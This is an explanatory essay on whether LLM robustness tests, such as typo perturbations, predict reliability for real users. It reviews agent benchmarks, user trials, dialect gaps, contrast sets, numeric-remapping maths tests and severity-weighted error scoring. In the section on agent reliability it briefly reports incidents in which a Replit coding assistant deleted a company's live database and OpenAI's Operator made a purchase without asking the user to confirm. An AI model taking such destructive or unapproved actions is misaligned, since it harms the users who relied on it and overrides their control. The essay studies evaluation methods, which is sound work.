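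The paper's headline claim is more dramatic but less convincing. Hussain and Nielbo write that a language model seemed necessary for over 90% of synthetic queries, but only 27.8% of real queries needed one. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the ordinary search found nothing. Counts in their appendix imply that the same rule would give about 21% to 38% for the synthetic sets, which means much of the contrast comes from using two different definitions of need.

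In some datasets, real prompts are longer than test prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports an average of 499 tokens for WildBench, which takes its prompts from real chats, and 92 for MT-Bench, a widely used set of written test questions. WildBench's creators selected challenging requests, so 499 is not the length of a typical message. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examined story requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found them quite unlike the short, artificial prompts in story-writing benchmarks. Users also revised their prompts repeatedly. Of the prompts that the researchers could trace to an earlier version, 94.2% had that version in a different conversation, so these users were rewording their requests in a new chat rather than correcting the model in the same one.

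There is therefore no single style of real input for a perturbation program to imitate. People type two words into an encyclopedia and several paragraphs into a chatbot, and a program that adds typos to a complete exam question reproduces neither. One of the Danish queries was "Human anatomy", which is not a longer question with errors added, and the system has to guess what the person wants to know. These analyses also don't count how often people make the specific errors used in robustness tests, although the logs could be used to do so.

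### Realistic rewrites for agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied perturbation testing to tasks closer to practical work. They tested 15 models as agents, which could use tools and take several steps to complete a task. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculation. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

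For each task, GPT-4o wrote five "naturalistic" versions with abbreviations, missing capitals, sentence fragments and minor typos. One version of a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" This is much more like ordinary typing than a text with half its words misspelled. But the rewrites didn't always preserve the task's difficulty. Another version asked directly for the population of Paris, which saves the agent a step.

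Prompt robustness in this study is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

prompt robustness = the smaller of (accuracy on rewrites ÷ clean accuracy) and 1.

For an agent that loses accuracy, the score is 1 minus the relative drop. An agent that does better on the rewrites scores 1, the same as one that doesn't change. Capping the score at 1 also makes steady agents look slightly fragile. If chance pushes the ratio of rewritten to original accuracy to 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the average score is 0.975 rather than 1.

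Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but the same kind of rewriting caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing. They didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a user would have to know which benchmark their own work resembles before using the score to predict how well a model will serve them.

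The study gives little reason to treat prompt robustness as a proxy for general reliability. It measures twelve properties, including whether an agent repeats its results, whether its stated confidence is accurate, and how well it handles broken tools. The paper reports no correlations between prompt robustness and the other properties, but some of its results suggest the links are weak. Most models scored close to the maximum for handling broken tools and altered data formats, while prompt robustness varied widely. Larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent from run to run. The overall reliability score isn't an independent check, because prompt robustness makes up one ninth of it.

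Rabanser and colleagues connect their measures to real failures. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a company's live database, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking the user to confirm, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They argue that their tests could have revealed each weakness before release, and they link prompt robustness to the Replit case, where rewording an instruction not to delete data might have shown that it was fragile. But they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards and did not run the tests on those products. With twelve measures to choose from, at least one was likely to fit. A test of prediction would score a set of products first and then record which ones failed.

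### A benchmark built around company tasks

ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal services, built a benchmark based on work its customers might give a model. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) had 11 models summarise support cases and chats, answer questions from documents, and extract details from requests. They separated edits to what a user types, such as spelling and tone, from edits to the company's prompt template. They also sent each prompt twice unchanged to see how much the answers varied without any edits.

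A model judge first decided whether an edit had changed the content of the answer. If it had, the researchers checked whether the quality had changed too, for example because the new summary left something out. Their score is

robustness = 1 − (share of answers with changed content) × (share of those with changed quality).

If 50 answers out of 100 change in content and 15 of those 50 also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 on the scale used in the results. An improvement in quality lowers the score as much as a decline does.

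| | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone and similar edits, all models | 85.5 |
| Moving parts of the template, all models | 76.3 |

Some edits reportedly lowered performance on particular quality measures by up to 40 points. Rearranging parts of the template affected answers more than small edits to the text did. The gap between Ministral and Llama, two models of the same size, would interest a company choosing a small model.

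The benchmark has the right tasks for predicting how well a model serves users, but it involves no actual users. GPT-4.1 generated the support cases and chats from a list of 420 IT problems. It also served as the judge and came second among the models tested, so a preference for its own style may have helped it. Bogavelli and colleagues chose quality measures that "could correlate with user satisfaction", but did not test that link.

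### What happens when people use the models

Experiments with real users show how much a test without them can miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios from a set of ten to 1,298 members of the public and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home.

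Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, so testing with simulated users would have greatly overestimated how well real users did.

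*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), in a later revision, summarises the trial's two explanations, that people and models exchanged incomplete information and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. A perturbed benchmark would not have caught either problem, since it supplies all the necessary information and scores the model's answer rather than the person's decision. The gap of at least 60 points in naming conditions is also many times larger than a strong model's typical drop under mild edits. The paper also points out that the participants were deciding about invented cases, not their own health.

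The trial tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing details, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Two studies from 2026 also compared simulated users with real people, but in customer service.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user. The average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated users, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States. Although the averages were close, simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real users on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated ones, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success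 rate was 60%.

Some of this is probably chance. The researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that failed a task five times in a row will often do better on a later attempt. The choice of simulated user also mattered. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

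Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave their details earlier, and complained less when the agent made a mistake, so agents generally succeeded more often with them. The benchmark's automatic check for success was only weakly related to how people rated the service. A study of predictive validity would therefore have to report task success and users' ratings separately.

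Some evidence supports simulation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.7 between the judgments of simulated users and those of humans in maths tutoring and document writing, once each simulated user had a profile describing a person's background and writing style. That may be enough to compare assistants, even if the simulated success rates are wrong.

The main concern with using simulated users to test robustness is that they write too tidily. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users' writing was too uniform compared with people's. A model that handles untidy messages poorly would rarely receive any from simulated users, so its weakness would not appear in the outcome that the robustness drop is supposed to predict.

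### The precedent from image recognition

Computer vision researchers faced a similar question some years earlier. They had tested image classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur or artificial fog, hoping that resistance to these changes would carry over to new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 models and 213 test conditions. Some conditions used synthetic corruptions, and others used real changes, such as newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object.

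More accurate models usually do better on the new photographs as well, so they measured

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the model's clean score.

A model has positive effective robustness only if it does better on changed images than other models with the same clean accuracy would. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that robustness to synthetic corruptions often brought little or no effective robustness to natural changes. Results were generally poor, with the main exception being training on larger and more varied data. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) later found that larger models and artificially altered training images did help with some real changes.

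The analogy applies better to the method than to the result. Effective robustness and b₂ in the equation above both measure what a robustness score adds to clean accuracy. But a program that adds misspellings imitates a common human error, whereas few photographs contain the kind of digital noise that researchers add. Language models are also trained on huge amounts of untidy text. Both facts give some reason to expect typo robustness to carry over better than noise robustness did. However, chats differ from exam questions in much more than spelling.

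A fairly cheap experiment could test the narrower part of the analogy without a user study. Researchers could collect real messages that contain mistakes, have people correct only the mistakes, and give models both versions. If the models that lose most from real mistakes also lose most from synthetic typos, the synthetic test measures the right weakness. The experiment wouldn't show how much that weakness matters to users.

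### Frequency times drop

Suppose the drops do carry over. Their average effect on users then depends on how often people write in each way. If fg is the share of messages in perturbation group g, and dg is the drop for that group, then

expected loss = sum over groups of fg × dg.

A 6-point drop that affects 10% of messages costs 0.6 points on average. The next table adds two more invented groups.

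| Kind of message | Share of messages | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light typos | 30% | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| No punctuation | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Strongly non-standard grammar | 10% | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| None of these | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.0 points |

The mean of the three drops is 2.5 points and the worst case is 6, so both of the usual summaries overstate the average loss in this example. The mean could understate it if the most damaging kind of message were the most common.

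The formula works only if each message belongs to one group. Messages with both typos and missing punctuation would need their own row, with a drop measured for that combination. The drops also have to be measured using edits as heavy as those people make, on the kinds of requests people send. A change to the template affects 100% of messages, so a 1-point loss from a poor template would lower accuracy as much as everything in the table combined. If all edits were interchangeable noise, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest, evaluators would need only the total share of untidy messages. Otherwise they need the frequency of each group, which robustness papers rarely report.

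An average loss of 0.6 points can be spread evenly across users or concentrated in a small group. If everyone writes in non-standard grammar a tenth of the time, each person loses 0.6 points. If a tenth of users always write that way, those users lose 6 points, or about three more wrong answers each over 50 requests, and everyone else loses nothing. A company can check for this by calculating the expected loss separately for each group of users, based on how often that group writes in each way.

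### Who bears the loss

Seshadri and colleagues found such a concentration in their customer-service experiment. They compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Both groups used the same agent on the same pool of tasks.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap |
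|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 points |

If one in ten of the company's customers belonged to the second group, the 11.2-point gap would lower its overall success rate by only 1.1 points, which the company might easily overlook.

The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may also have differed in how they handled the conversation or how much detail they gave. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so the 18.7-point figure is uncertain. Differences between young adults from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not significant. Researchers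 could isolate the effect of dialect by sending the agent the same requests written in both dialects.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested models' medical advice by changing the form of patients' messages but not the clinical facts, for example by adding typos, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language. Across four models, these changes made advice to manage the problem at home roughly 7% to 9% more common. The models also made more mistakes for female patients. The researchers chose the edits to imitate how vulnerable patients, such as people with limited English or health anxiety, might write. The results don't show how often such patients write that way or whether they would follow the advice.

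The same drop in accuracy can harm some groups of users more than others. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7 for safety when given no information about the user. It rated the same answers about 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of debt, illness or isolation. Adding some of these details to the user's question improved the advice but did not close the gap. This gap comes from users' circumstances rather than their wording, so a forecast of harm would have to multiply each group's frequency by its drop in accuracy and by how much a wrong answer harms that group. The study did not validate the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its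 size.

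## Which failures do surface perturbations leave out?

A robustness drop is the difference between two scores, so an error that appears in both versions of a question cancels out. Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days, and a customer who bought a kettle 20 days ago asks a chatbot whether she can return it. A tester adds a typo, which shouldn't affect the answer. In another version, the tester changes 20 days to 40, which should reverse the answer.

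| | 20 days | 20 days, with a typo | 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model B | No | No | No |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three models give the same answer with and without the typo, so their robustness drop on this question is zero. But model B gets the original refund wrong, which clean accuracy reveals. Model C ignores the number of days, and this fault appears only when the tester changes a fact.

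### Errors that every version shares

Clean accuracy can reveal a consistent error only if the benchmark covers the subject and its stored answers are right. Stored answers go out of date. When the UK consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT directed people looking for lost pensions to an advisory service that no longer exists. Rewording these questions would probably not have exposed the errors, and a benchmark written before the tax change would have marked the old rates correct. To catch such errors, evaluators need regularly updated answers. They can also report the share of questions a model gets wrong in every version.

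A benchmark's stored answers can also be wrong from the start. In 2024, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues argued in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* that researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score near the top, and blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. Some of those errors may be real failures. The team removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions from ten benchmarks, so that a reliable model should score 100%, and found that the leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks.

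### Edits that should change the answer

Contrast sets test for model C's fault, which researchers call excessive invariance. A person builds one by making small edits to a test question that change its correct answer, such as altering a few words of a film review so that praise becomes criticism. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) presents contrast sets that experts wrote by hand for ten language datasets. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals. The paper also reports how often a model gets every question in a set right, and model C would fail the kettle set by this measure.

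A low score on edited questions is useful only alongside a test of harmless edits. Two rates are needed:

stability = share of harmless edits after which the answer stays the same,

sensitivity = share of answer-changing edits after which the model gives the new correct answer.

On the kettle question, model C is stable but not sensitive. A model that switches between yes and no whenever the text changes could have perfect sensitivity but no stability.

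Improving one rate can harm the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) showed that training image classifiers to resist tiny changes could make them worse at responding to changes that altered what people saw in the picture. Language models may not behave the same way, but developers who train a model to ignore rewording should check that it still responds to changed facts.

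### New numbers in old problems

Maths problems suit this kind of test because a program can calculate the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on average than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was very small for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

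Paraphrasing a problem may not expose a memorised answer. If a model has memorised that the answer is 72, it may still recognise the reworded problem, and 72 is still correct. Changing the numbers can expose the memorisation because 72 is then wrong.

The templates in *GSM-Symbolic* took manual work. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated that work in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one of their examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72.

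1. A language model writes the calculation as a formula, April + April ÷ 2.
2. A program checks that the formula gives the stored answer, 72.
3. The language model proposes new values, here 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May.
4. The program calculates the new answer, 30 + 30 ÷ 5 = 36.
5. The language model lists the phrases to replace, and the program replaces them.

The starting set was 1,885 GSM8K problems that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (120B) had answered correctly. Only 732 altered problems passed all the checks, partly because longer problems often mention the same quantity in several places.

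| Model | Accuracy with new numbers | Reported drop | Highest possible accuracy on the 1,885 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 87.8% | 12.2 points | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 88.0% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 86.3% |

The reported drops all start from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had answered every original correctly. Gemma4 got 1,627 of the full 2,000 problems right, so it got at most 86.3% of the 1,885 right. If the 732 retained problems are typical, its accuracy fell by at most about 12 points, rather than 26, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by at most about 7. The retained problems may have been easier than the rest, in which case both models' accuracy fell by more than that.

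Even the 12-point drop for GPT-OSS may be partly due to chance. Barker and colleagues chose problems that it had answered correctly in one run, and it might have missed some of them on a second attempt with the same numbers. They also acknowledge that some replies were cut off or hard to read automatically. But under the same procedure, GPT-OSS lost only 1.2 points on MAWPS and none on MultiArith, which both have shorter problems. Chance and faulty edits therefore seem to matter little on simple problems, though they could matter more on GSM8K. Repeated runs of the original problems would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

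### Easy tasks that models fail some of the time

A test made by changing the numbers in benchmark questions is still built on those questions. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new set of elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four related tasks, which are meant to test whether a model that can do something easy does it every time.

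A model with a 90% chance of answering a prompt correctly on each of four independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once (99.99%) but has only a 66% chance of succeeding every time. The main score in Humanity's First Exam is stricter. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

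The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so in 92.4%. About 2.2% of its answers were wrong and about 7.6% of families failed, so it got roughly three in ten answers wrong within the failed families. Someone who tried one of those tasks once would probably get a correct answer and might then trust the model with that task.

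These families are not surface perturbations. Faisal describes each one as a starting question and three variations that keep the logic but change the wording, objects or layout. A different photograph of mugs, for example, can have a different correct count and be harder to read. A model could therefore fail a family because its answers vary randomly between attempts, because one variation is harder, or both. Kelly and colleagues also measure whether a model succeeds on every attempt at each prompt, which helps to separate these causes.

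A typo test would also miss most of the failures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and typos would alter the question but not the picture. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounting objects for 23%. The exam does lean towards vision, with images in 316 of its 544 prompts (58%). More reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text.

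Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. Because they were looking for embarrassing mistakes, such mistakes are more common on the exam than in ordinary use. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions.

People do worse on the exam than its name suggests. At least three of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, but their average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%, below that of the top models. People would presumably score lower too if they had to give 16 correct answers in a row. The exam is therefore better evidence that models fail intermittently on easy tasks than that they fail more often than people.

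### The same words on another day

Users can also get different answers by asking the same question on different days. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity checked repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

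Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These two kinds of error can be stable, so paraphrasing a question or repeating it daily would not necessarily reveal them.

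According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, a consistent chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different ways. Full Fact scores timeliness separately, which is sensible because some answers should change. For example, if a government raises a benefit, a chatbot that keeps giving the old amount is consistent but wrong.

A different answer on Monday could come from random choice of words, new search results or an update to the model. Evaluators can distinguish a change over time from ordinary randomness by asking each question several times a day and calculating

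effect of the date = agreement between repeats on the same day − agreement between repeats on different days.

If the effect is near zero, the chatbot is about as consistent from day to day as from minute to minute. If it is large, evaluators can check whether the newer answers are more accurate. Running a perturbed benchmark on a single afternoon can't measure this effect, even with the correction for random noise.

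### Requests spread over several messages

Benchmark questions are normally complete, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Someone might ask a chatbot to plan a weekend away, then mention that there are four travellers, then that one of them uses a wheelchair. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, average scores were 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

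In the paper's control condition, the models received all the pieces in one message, as a list, and kept about 95% of their original score. Most of the loss therefore came from receiving the information gradually. Because the list is close to a paraphrase of the original instruction, a surface perturbation test would have found only a small drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly and separated two quantities:

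aptitude = the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task,

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 15% but more than doubled unreliability, so the worst conversations became much worse even though the best were still fairly good. Models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and kept it after the user had supplied those details.

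These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% shouldn't be applied to current ones. The simulated user also followed a script, whereas a real person might correct the wrong assumption or forget to mention the wheelchair at all. In the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, incomplete exchanges of information were one explanation for people's poor results. Humanity's First Exam would not detect this problem either, because each task is a single turn. Evaluators can measure it by running a model several times with all the facts given at once and several times with the same facts given one at a time.

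### Missing facts and false premises

Sometimes the user never supplies a fact that the answer depends on, and the best response is to ask for it. The consumer group Which? asked chatbots about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without saying that the traveller was in the UK. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all gave information that did not apply to a UK consumer. For example, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back over 60 to 180 days of a person's health, but UK insurers generally don't work this way. The chatbots could have asked which country the traveller lived in, or at least made clear which country they were describing.

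Surface perturbations don't test how a model handles a message that lacks information needed for the answer, because researchers try to discard any edit that removes that information. The best response to such an unclear message might be to ask for clarification, but a benchmark that accepts only the stored answer would mark that response wrong.

Surface perturbations can miss a chatbot's failure to correct a false premise. In a 2025 test, the consumer group Which? asked a question about ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts in the UK, and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave guidance that could lead someone to break the tax rules. A paraphrase of the question would still contain the wrong figure, so a chatbot could give the same bad advice every time and appear robust.

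*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models recognise when not to answer, using 20 datasets that include questions with missing information, false premises and unknown answers. In its tests of 20 models, larger models were hardly better at this, and training models to reason made them worse on average. The models tested are now more than a year old.

A test of this ability also has to include ordinary questions. Otherwise a chatbot could score well by querying every question, which would annoy its users.

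| Request | Good response | What to count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All the necessary facts | Answer | Asking a needless question |
| A necessary fact missing | Ask for it, or state the assumption | Answering as if the fact were known |
| A true premise | Answer | Disputing the premise |
| A false premise | Correct it, then help | Accepting the premise |

A tester can write all four versions of the same request and report the four failure rates separately, because a single average would not show whether a chatbot asks too many questions or too few.

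### Harmless and dangerous errors

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, although some mistakes do much more harm than others. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers that seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave to common voter questions before the US midterm elections.

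The study counted errors that could affect someone's vote separately from errors in general. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. By this count, more than half of the faulty answers were unlikely to mislead anyone in a way that mattered. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. According to the summary, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

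The direction of an error can determine how harmful it is, but errors in either direction lower benchmark accuracy equally. In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to register. If the dates had been too early by the same amount, most people would simply have registered sooner.

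Rewording can also make errors more serious without making them more common. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with the same accuracy before and after rewording, but make more serious errors on the reworded versions.

| | Correct | Harmless errors | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Reworded | 90 | 5 | 5 |

The robustness drop is zero, but there are five times as many dangerous errors. Something similar may happen with medical advice. When Gourabathina and colleagues changed the form of patients' messages, models more often advised patients to manage the problem at home. Wrongly advising a seriously ill person to stay home is usually worse than sending a healthy one to the doctor.

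Evaluators can weight errors by severity:

expected harm = sum over severity levels of (share of answers with an error at that level × weight of that level).

If harmless errors have a weight of 1 and dangerous errors a weight of 20, the expected harm per answer in the example rises from 0.29 to 1.05. If dangerous errors have a weight of 5, it rises only from 0.14 to 0.30. Experts in the subject should set the weights before they see the models' answers. Publishing the number of errors at each severity level lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.
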